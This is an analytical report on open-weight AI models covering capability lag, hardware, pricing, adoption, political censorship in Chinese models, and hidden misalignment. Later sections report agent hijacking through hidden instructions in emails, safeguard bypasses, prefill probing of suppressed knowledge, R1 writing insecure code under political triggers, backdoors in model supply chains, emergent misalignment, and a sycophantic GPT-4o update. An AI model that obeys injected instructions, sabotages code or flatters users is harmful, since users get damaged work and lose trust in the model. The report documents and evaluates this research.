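Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models caught up in half the time in each new era. In the most recent, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. AISI reports that the cyber lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and has since fallen. However, Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and Raschka's figures for the lag at release show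 no steady decline. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and in 2026 K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind and Ergo was 175. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, judged that the gap was holding steady at about six months and expected it to be six to nine months in future. The halving that Cloutier and colleagues found also depends on when each era is taken to start, and three eras are very few to base a trend on.

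Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose themselves, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because the products Anthropic has built around it are better. This is a good reason not to put too much weight on any of these numbers.

### What a few months are worth

Customers buy work, so a lag in months means little until someone translates it into tasks. Mozilla did this with data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind on this measure, while the length of task that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. The best closed model could therefore handle tasks longer by a factor of:

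2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

Mozilla used Opus 4.6 as its example, which could do jobs of up to about twelve hours before it failed more than half the time. The matching open model's limit would be about seven hours. Both could do a three-hour job, and neither would be much use for a week-long one. The closed provider has an advantage on jobs between those lengths, and can charge most for it there. Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, so the useful limits are shorter for both models.

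The closed models' advantage also varies by occupation. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 led every closed model in blind comparisons of website code when it came out. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional office work, Fable 5 was ahead of Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which implies it would win about 63% of comparisons. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was further behind on long documents. In a test with several facts hidden in a million-token text, it found 41% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89%. An open model may therefore fully replace a closed one for a web design firm but not for a law firm.

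### How much memory a model needs

A model must fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The weights need:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually train models with about 16 bits per parameter, then save space by rounding the numbers to fewer bits, which is called quantization. At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. The published files take up 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot kept some of the weights at 16 bits, as a Hugging Face user who worked through the release explains.

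Because of that extra tenth, K3 does not fit on a standard server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. Its files come to 1,561 gigabytes, and the eight chips together hold at most 1,536, or 192 each. Spheron, a company that rents out such machines, also warns that the model will not load on one. For older H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, Spheron gives the minimum as 32 chips in four connected servers. Eight of NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips are enough, according to the cloud service CometAPI. These are the minimums for running the model at all. Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving it in production. All three companies sell computing or access to models, so they gain when readers decide against buying their own machines, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

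K3's design makes sharing a machine especially attractive. Most of its weights sit in 896 groups called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them for any one token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the number of parameters used per token as 104 billion, less than 4% of the total. The machine therefore does only about as much arithmetic as it would for a medium-sized model, but it needs enough memory for all the weights because the next token may use different experts. A single user would pay for 1.56 terabytes of very fast memory and leave most of it idle. A host can use the same memory to serve thousands of customers and split the cost between them.

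At the other extreme, Muse Glimmer's 29.6 billion parameters would take 59 gigabytes at 16 bits and 15 at 4 bits. Besides the 16.8-gigabyte compressed version, Meta offers a 19.7-gigabyte one for graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory. Over 15 tests, Meta measured an average loss of accuracy from compression of 1.0% for the smaller version and 0.2% for the larger. On a MacBook with an M4 Max chip, the smaller version wrote about 24 tokens a second. With a small helper model that guesses the next tokens for the main one to check, it reached 38, which is faster than most people read.

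People who run a model at home mainly give up quality. In September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best open model overall was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's main index. The best that ran on a single server was ten points behind, and the best that ran on a single chip was 23 behind. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the leading models of the day within a year. So someone willing to rent an open model can use one a few months behind, while someone who wants to keep every prompt on a desktop computer may have to accept one closer to a year behind.

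### Renting an open model

Most people who use a large open-weight model will therefore rent it from a host, and this market is already big. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. The comparison leaves out ChatGPT and uses figures from different months, but it shows that the use of hosted open models extends well beyond hobbyists.

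Customers can choose among more sellers for open models than for closed ones. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), a study of OpenRouter, found that 16 hosts offered DeepSeek-V3 there, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Customers could buy Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 through five channels, but all five charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

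In the summer of 2025, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million input tokens, weighted by use, and closed models cost $1.86. Nagle and Yue credit competition between hosts for most of this difference, but their evidence for that explanation is weaker than their evidence for the difference itself. Among open models, the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price was −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for only about 5% of the variation in price. Even without competition, a correlation like that could arise because small models are both cheap to run and easy to host. Open models may also be cheaper because hosts don't have to recover the cost of training them when someone else has released them for free. Some hosts matched Moonshot's price for Kimi K3 instead of undercutting it, which is another reason to doubt the explanation, although the model's licence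 may discourage large hosts from charging less.

Having several hosts helps when one raises its price. On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the previous level, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model. DeepSeek's customers could avoid the increase by using the same model through another host.

### Savings that customers leave on the table

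Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens that went through OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and received about 96% of the spending, even though open models cost roughly a sixth as much and scored about 90% as high on GPQA. After allowing for price and test scores, open models were still used 63% to 88% less than comparable closed ones.

To work out what this cost customers, Nagle and Yue took each closed model in each week of the summer and looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a given test. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, cost $2.00 per million input tokens and scored 67% on GPQA, while the open Qwen3 235B cost $0.18 and scored 75%. Where they found such a model, they calculated the bill if every user of the closed one had switched. Total spending fell by between 57% and 80%, depending on the test and on how they chose the replacement,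 with a median of 70.6%. They then applied that figure to an estimate of the whole market in 2025:

0.706 × $35.1 billion = $24.8 billion a year

The $24.8 billion estimate has been widely cited, but nearly all of it is extrapolation, because OpenRouter carries less than 1% of the market. The calculation assumes that a higher test score means a better product, which people who prefer Fable 5 to the higher-scoring Kimi K3 would dispute. It also assumes that switching is free. MIT Sloan reports that Nagle thinks companies are right to worry about the cost of moving, though he believes other concerns rest on misconceptions. Some of the savings also do not require open models, since customers could, as Nagle and Yue acknowledge, have moved from an expensive closed model to a better and cheaper closed one. Nagle works for both MIT and the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source.

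The sum is better read as what customers will pay to stay with their current provider. It suggests that, in the formula for the highest price a provider can charge, the cost of switching plus the value of everything customers care about that tests miss is often very large. If so, a closed provider can charge several times the price of an equally capable open model before many customers leave.

OpenRouter's figures have changed a good deal since then. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on August 3, 2026, after Google had led for 51 weeks. But OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare models, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and everyone who runs a model on their own machine. Nagle and Yue think the bias on balance exaggerates the use of open models, which would strengthen their finding that open models are neglected. Token counts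 are also a poor guide to revenue when prices differ so much.

### Trying a model and relying on it

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI features to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models had them in production, meaning in a product that people rely on, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

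Cost and operational work seem to be bigger obstacles than poor quality. In Mozilla's breakdown, 27% of respondents complained of the cost of machines, 26% of security and compliance, 24% of maintenance and 23% of the difficulty of deploying and scaling a model. Only 17% thought that the models performed too badly. Developers who had given up on open models differed from those who stayed mainly in naming operational problems more often. A closed provider handles most of that work behind its API, and so does a good host of open models, so these complaints matter most to companies that run models themselves.

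SlashData also found that large enterprises were much better than small businesses at getting closed models into production (73% against 54%), but only slightly better with open models (57% against 53%). It concludes that the barrier for open models is a lack of tools rather than money or expertise, since large companies have plenty of both. That is plausible, though large companies also tend to want security certificates and privacy terms, which Mozilla says closed providers include by default.

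The gap in production rates exaggerates how far open models are behind. An open model costs nothing to download, so more people will try one without serious plans for it, and that alone would lower the share that reaches production. Multiplying use by production rate gives a fairer comparison. About 40% of all developers surveyed had an open model in production (79% × 51%), and about 45% had a closed one (71% × 63%). Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but these figures neither strongly favor open models nor show them failing. The half of developers who use both kinds may matter most to closed providers, because a company that already has an open model working can shift more tasks to it at little cost.

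### Whether open models have lowered closed prices

Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model of GPT-4's quality fell about 60-fold in 45 months, halving roughly every seven and a half months. Open models surely contributed, since they are often the cheapest choice. But the measure follows whichever seller is cheapest at the time, so it also reflects better chips, smaller models and competition between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It cannot show what closed providers would have charged if nobody had published any weights.

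A better test is whether a closed provider cuts a model's price once an open model catches up with it. Nagle and Yue found that prices within each family of models stayed roughly fixed over the summer of 2025, while much cheaper open models overtook several popular closed ones. AISI's costs suggest the same for a later period. A 100-million-token run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, and the same with Opus 4.6 three months later. The same run would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model with cheaper tokens may need more of them to finish a task, but on tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

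Closed providers' revenues have not visibly suffered either. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion a year in revenue since May 2025, a period in which open models became good enough for much of the same programming work. This growth suggests that open models have not yet forced the company to choose between lowering prices and losing customers, though it might have charged even more without competition.

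Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open models had disappeared and their users had moved to the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality, total spending on OpenRouter would have risen by 1.0% to 3.5%. The increase is small because few people used open models and because closed providers already sold cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. But the estimate assumes that closed prices would stay the same, while the argument for open models as a check is that closed prices would rise without them. Nagle and Yue think open models probably do hold closed prices down, though they did not measure this.

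Any such effect is most likely at the cheap end of the market, where Flash Lite and its rivals compete directly with open models for simple, high-volume work. At the high end, customers pay for what open models can't yet do. In Mozilla's September comparison, Kimi K3 cost 30% as much as Fable 5 and scored two points lower. Anthropic could keep its higher price because enough customers were still willing to pay it.

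## How political censorship gets into released models, and what tests have found

A cheap and capable open-weight model is a weaker check on closed providers if it comes with someone else's restrictions. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, where the law limits what AI services may tell the public about politics. Whether those limits affect users outside China depends on where the developer put them.

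### Filters that stay on the server and training that travels

A developer can censor a hosted model without changing its weights, by filtering questions and answers on its own servers. The user then sees an error message or a prewritten reply. Pan and Xu found that certain prompts made Baidu's Ernie Bot app suggest a change of topic and then erase the conversation (*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026). People who download a model's weights don't get these filters.

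Built-in censorship is part of the weights, so every copy of the model has it. It can come from pre-training, if the developer removes texts about an event so that the model never learns of it. It can also come from post-training, which can teach a model to withhold information it learned earlier. The difference matters to anyone who wants the missing information, because prompting can't recover a fact that was absent from the training data.

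Questions about Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army crushed protests in 1989, show the difference between these layers. When DeepSeek's R1 became popular in January 2025, the company's app turned such questions away and suggested another subject, which a filter alone could have done. But *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) found that the downloadable R1 also refused to discuss the square's historical significance, and that it left blank the reasoning it normally writes before answering. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler et al., 2025) found that an American model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, did not refuse sensitive subjects from Chinese history.

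Rager and colleagues also showed that R1's training had not removed its knowledge of the student-led protests. When they started the model's reasoning with the words "I know that", it went on to describe the protests. Much of R1's censorship therefore comes from post-training.

Adding this kind of censorship takes very little data. Naseh and colleagues trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,000 examples of good reasoning and some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 censored answers included, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It scored 81% on a set of mathematics problems, against 85% when trained without the censored answers, and its scores on two other tests rose slightly. A customer who chose a model by its test scores would not have noticed the censorship. The model also began to censor other Chinese topics that the added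 answers did not mention.

### What Chinese law requires

Seven Chinese government bodies jointly issued the main legal text, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities. Article 17 requires services that could shape public opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. Pan and Xu report that 238 services completed this filing in 2024.

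Article 2 of the rules covers services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API, and exempts companies that develop AI without offering it to that public. This is narrower than Pan and Xu's description, in which every Chinese model needs government approval before release. A company that only published weights for foreigners would seem to fall outside the rules. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all serve the Chinese public too, and training a separate uncensored model for everyone else would cost money and invite political trouble.

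Companies cannot rely on a filter alone, because a Chinese national standard also sets rules for their training data. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out tests that support the filing process. Providers must check a random sample from each source of training data and reject the whole source if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. For example, if 60 of 1,000 pages sampled from a foreign news site failed, the provider could not train the model on any of the site's pages. Providers must also filter all the data they keep.

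The standard then requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. The answers are assessed before any other program has processed them, so a developer can only pass by changing the model. Some of the risks would be familiar to regulators anywhere, but CSET noted of an earlier draft that others, such as guidance on questions about China's political system and history, were specific to the country's censored internet.

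Under the standard, providers must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or meant to draw out illegal content, and must answer all others. This gives them a reason to train models to recite an approved answer instead of declining. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft the standard, so they knew the tests well. It took effect only in November 2025, after R1's release, although an earlier technical document had covered similar topics since February 2024. The compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions points out that the standard is formally only recommended. In the introduction to its translation, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard.

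### Refusals, omissions and false statements

A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. An omission is harder to notice because the answer looks complete, especially to someone who doesn't already know the missing fact. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model answered that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

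When asked about Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, a Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Even a careful reader would miss the error unless they already knew who Liu was. Pan and Xu point out that well-informed people often ask such questions just to test a model, while people who know little ask to learn, so the harm falls mostly on the less informed.

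Researchers disagree about whether to count false answers as censorship. A model may have called Liu a Japanese scientist because its training data contained too little about him, not because anyone instructed it to lie. Pan and Xu count completely wrong answers because they keep correct information from the user, whatever the cause. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, exclude such answers on the grounds that a company is unlikely to train its model to make things up.

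Detecting omissions requires a standard for what a full answer would contain. Noels and colleagues based theirs on agreement between models. If at least 80% of the models accused a politician of a particular crime, the researchers recorded an omission for any model that did not. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the reasoning of DeepSeek's model with its final answer, a method that works only for models with visible reasoning.

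### How much Chinese models censor

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, usually in 100 separate conversations each. They took the subjects from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's model 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

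The two groups differed less clearly in how often they were wrong. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models, but Baichuan's and ChatGLM's were wrong only about 8% of the time.

Pan and Xu think regulation is an important cause of the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models, but they say their study cannot prove it. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was also the only one of them released before the 2023 measures took effect. Chinese models learn from Chinese text, which decades of censorship have thinned out, but this does not seem to explain the whole gap, because asking in English reduced refusals by much less than the size of the gap. Weak engineering does not explain it either, since the gap shrank sharply on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu reached the models through APIs, so filters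 on a host's servers may account for some of the refusals.

Naseh and colleagues studied censorship in the weights themselves. They gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o on subjects that Chinese censors had deleted from the internet, and threw out any that American models flagged as harmful. From the rest, they kept the 10,030 English questions that R1 censored. They then translated these questions and tried them on DeepSeek's other models.

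| DeepSeek model | Language | Censored answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | English | 100%, because of how they chose the questions |
| R1 | Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1 | Korean | 81.3% |
| R1 | Farsi | 61.2% |
| V3, the general model behind R1 | English | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1 | English | 0.15% to 0.30% |

Only 2.7% of R1's censored English answers were refusals. The rest were stock statements praising China or its policies, which a count of refusals alone would have missed. For instance, a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement produced the statement that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

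The table doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would run into censorship, because its questions are ones that R1 was known to censor. In a fairer sample of 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, R1 still censored all 30 answers on 66 of the topics. But those topics came from an archive of deleted articles, and most people rarely ask about them.

The way Naseh and colleagues chose the questions also exaggerates the difference between V3 and R1. Still, the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, found a change in the same direction with its own questions. V3 gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese, compared with 30% for R1 (China Media Project, 2025). An update called R1-0528 relied even more on answers that read like official statements, so DeepSeek's models had become more censored as they became more useful.

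### Contradictory results on copies and derivatives

The distilled models showed almost no censorship, which looks encouraging because small models are the ones people can run at home. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a similar case. One of DeepSeek's open models answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

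Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-70B, the largest of the distilled models, censored about one answer in 700, but Rager and colleagues found that it refused requests in every category of Chinese politics they examined, from Tibet to Covid-19.

Naseh and colleagues asked a fixed list of questions, while Rager and colleagues started the model's reply with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and let it finish the list. They then had the model write six requests about each topic it named, gave those requests back to it, and counted the topic as forbidden if it refused at least half. They started the next round from the confirmed topics. On a model whose refusal training is public, this method found 83% of the forbidden topics, compared with 77% from asking directly for a list. On DeepSeek-R1-70B, asking directly revealed none of the political topics.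 A search designed to find refusals will find more of them than a fixed list of questions, but that hardly seems enough to explain so large a gap between the two teams' results, and nobody has yet reconciled them.

The same search exposed a problem in R1-1776, a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. Perplexity had tested it on a fixed set of questions and found no censorship. Rager and colleagues also found none when they ran a 70-billion-parameter version at full precision. When they quantized it to 8 bits, it refused to discuss ten groups of political topics, and its refusal to explain Tiananmen Square used the same words as the original R1's. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service had been using the 8-bit version, and Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

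Hosts and home users often run compressed copies, so tests on the full-precision weights may not describe the model that people actually use.

### The American government's tests

CAISI also measures how often a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. It runs downloaded weights on its own servers, so filters in a Chinese app can't affect the answers. Its first set had 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The score is the average share of the relevant talking points that a model agrees with. For example, an answer that endorses one of four relevant talking points scores 25%.

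Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. CAISI later used a larger question set, on which Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, but 7% in English and even lower in Spanish and Arabic. The two sets of scores are not comparable.

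CAISI's figures make the censorship look much milder than the 100% and 81% in *R1dacted*, mainly because CAISI did not select questions that a model was already known to censor. They also suggest that people who write in English, Spanish or Arabic meet far less censorship than people who write in Chinese. CAISI is hardly neutral, however. NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quotes the commerce secretary boasting that "American AI dominates". But academics who were not trying to promote American AI also found that Chinese models censor more.

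The DeepSeek evaluation also tested security. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read, to try to make the agent obey them instead of its user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to obey the hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

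These faults are not inherent in Chinese or open-weight models. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and none worked. Attacks designed for the model eventually succeeded, but took more attempts than with other open-weight models and fewer than with American closed ones. GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused to help in ten tests that involved building working exploits. CAISI and its British counterpart found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations either.

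Neither of these 2026 assessments includes a censorship score. Representative Ro Khanna complained about this in an August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). He cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing censorship findings, even though the Trump administration's AI plan had told it to study the subject. The public therefore has good measurements of hacking ability in the newest and most popular Chinese models, but few measurements of their political slant.

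Some independent work has partly filled the gap. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), tested how Chinese models answer questions about human rights, opposition movements and minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messages in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Some answers ignored the country in question and discussed China's official positions instead. Sensitive subjects seem to trigger these messages even when the question has nothing to do with China.

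### What Western models leave out

Western models also refuse questions and omit information, but on different subjects and for different reasons. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models from five countries to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages, and collected 156,486 answers. About 3.3% were refusals. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about Chinese figures, and two Russian models when asked about Russians. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

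Many of Gemini's refusals were error messages from filters around the model. Customers using Google's API could switch most of these filters off, but people using the app could not. France's Mistral had the next-highest refusal rate among Western models, although some of its refusals may have been accurate statements that it did not recognise a name.

Claude rarely refused but often left out accusations or praise that most other models included. Baidu's model also left these out often, but it had few refusals about Chinese figures, so it would have looked fairly open if Noels and colleagues had counted only refusals. Both models gave shorter answers than most, so some omissions may be due to brevity rather than censorship. The evidence on Chinese politicians is especially thin because the models agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 in the sample.

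AI models now rarely refuse outright to discuss books that American schools and libraries have restricted. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) reports 40,800 tests on six models (Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok and two Chinese models). The models declined to discuss a book in 0.07% of cases, or about 29 times. Instead, they added warnings and hedges, and the number varied with the kind of book and how the question was asked. Those warnings could sway a parent deciding what a child may read without the parent noticing the model's influence.

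Noels and colleagues cite research in which a large Llama model leaned towards progressive positions, while smaller models stayed closer to neutral. Anthropic scored Claude at 94% for even-handedness, but the company wrote and ran that test itself.

Chinese censorship also gets into Western models through their training data. Fortune (2026) described a study in *Nature* that looked for Chinese state media in a widely used collection of training text. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, although there was no evidence that Beijing had deliberately targeted either company. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a program that recognises censored Chinese writing with 91% accuracy, and found traces of censorship in every model it tested.

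Whether Western companies censor their models depends on the definition of censorship. Pan and Xu use the word only for restrictions that a government makes companies impose, while Noels and colleagues apply it to any refusal or omission, deliberate or not. The user misses the same information either way, but the narrower definition matters for the argument about checks on power. A user who dislikes Google's caution can switch to a competitor that chose differently, whereas every company that serves the Chinese public has to follow the same rules.

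### Spreading a government's line and measuring it

Open weights can carry those rules to people who never chose a Chinese product, because companies and governments build their own chatbots on Chinese models and users may not know it. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes a chatbot for Ugandan languages built by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-3. It repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers working from Chinese models consistently struggled to remove this kind of guidance. DeepSeek even refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

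CAISI's low censorship scores in languages other than Chinese are a reason not to exaggerate the effect. Most of what people ask an AI model has nothing to do with politics, and a firm that uses Kimi to write software may never see a censored answer. The danger is greater in schools, newsrooms and search engines, where a small slant reaches many people who are trying to learn something.

Open weights at least let outsiders look for censorship, as Stanley argued. Anyone can keep an exact copy of R1, write the start of its reasoning and repeat a test years later without DeepSeek's permission. Rager and colleagues could run their search on one closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic let customers write the beginning of a reply. The APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not allow this. In this respect, researchers can examine a censored Chinese model more thoroughly than most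 American ones.

Rager and colleagues acknowledge that, without the training data, nobody can tell from the weights whether a model refuses because of a deliberate rule or an accident of training. Their disagreement with Naseh and colleagues over the same published file also shows that access to the weights does not guarantee a clear answer. Measurements also help only the people who hear about them, so a paper on R1 gives no warning to the user of a Ugandan chatbot.

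Like Stanley, Noels and colleagues hope for a variety of models, and they want them to come from different regions. Open weights make that easier, but most of the popular open-weight models are Chinese, so there is less variety than one might expect from the number of models. Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek differ in price and skills, but they all say similarly little about Liu Xiaobo.

Models are a better check on each other's censorship when they come from different countries. A Chinese open-weight model may discuss an American politician whom Gemini's filters block, and an American model will usually explain what happened at Tiananmen Square. But people have to consult both models to benefit, and they have little reason to try a second one after reading a fluent answer that leaves something out.

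## Hidden misalignment and backdoors: what outsiders can check

Anyone who suspects a model of political censorship can ask it about Tiananmen Square. Other faults are harder to look for because nobody would guess what triggers them. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, even though these subjects were irrelevant to the programming. R1 gave no warning, and in one example it described its faulty payment code as following "PayPal's best practices".

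Researchers call a model's behaviour misaligned when it departs from what the developer or user intends in ways that can cause harm. Misalignment can arise by accident, or somebody can plant it. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Open weights give outsiders more ways to search for both, but any fault that nobody finds stays permanently in the copies people have downloaded.

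### Insecure code for Tibet

CrowdStrike, an American security company, wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the model's instructions. One version said nothing about who the code was for, and the others added a detail such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". CrowdStrike tried every combination five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model, and used another AI model to score their security. A person also scored 85 of the answers, and the AI judge was 91% accurate at spotting the vulnerable ones. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the results.

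When the prompt had no added detail, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The security publication Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model in the same test, so R1 was normally competitive. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

Each combination of details produced only 250 answers, so the difference is between about 48 vulnerable answers and 68. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would turn up by chance once or twice in 120 comparisons, so the Tibet figure proves little by itself. Stronger evidence is that the details with significant effects included Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, because chance alone would not favor subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

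CrowdStrike also asked for a complete web application in a prompt about Uyghurs that contained several triggers. R1 built a working site with sign-up and an administrator's page, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. Every repeated attempt had severe flaws. A site for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

DeepSeek could have trained R1 to sabotage certain customers, but CrowdStrike thinks this is unlikely. It considers it more plausible that political training taught R1 to associate these groups with bad things, and that this association led it to write bad code. The cause may also be more ordinary, such as unusual instructions interfering with the model's coding. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, and DeepSeek has not published the training data that might help.

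### From R1 into other models

CrowdStrike found a similar pattern, often stronger, in DeepSeek-R1-70B, the distilled model built on Meta's Llama. A company that chose this model because of its American base would still have got R1's fault.

Another developer can fine-tune such a model for customer service, and someone else can compress the result and upload it under a new name. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that long supply chains like this give any single participant a chance to introduce a backdoor and make it harder to work out who is responsible. If DeepSeek corrected R1, the Llama version and every model built from it would keep the fault until someone retrained them.

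Closed developers can act much faster. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and the company could not have recalled.

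The GPT-4o case also shows that outsiders can find a serious fault without the weights if it appears in ordinary use. But central control helps fix a fault only when the developer wants it gone. A developer that had planted a fault could remove it before an inspection and put it back afterwards, though it could not change copies of the weights that other people had already saved.

### When narrow training spreads

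CrowdStrike's preferred explanation draws on an experiment from earlier in 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. A version trained on secure code did not behave this way. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

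The measured rate of the effect depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original team had picked after seeing which ones gave interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

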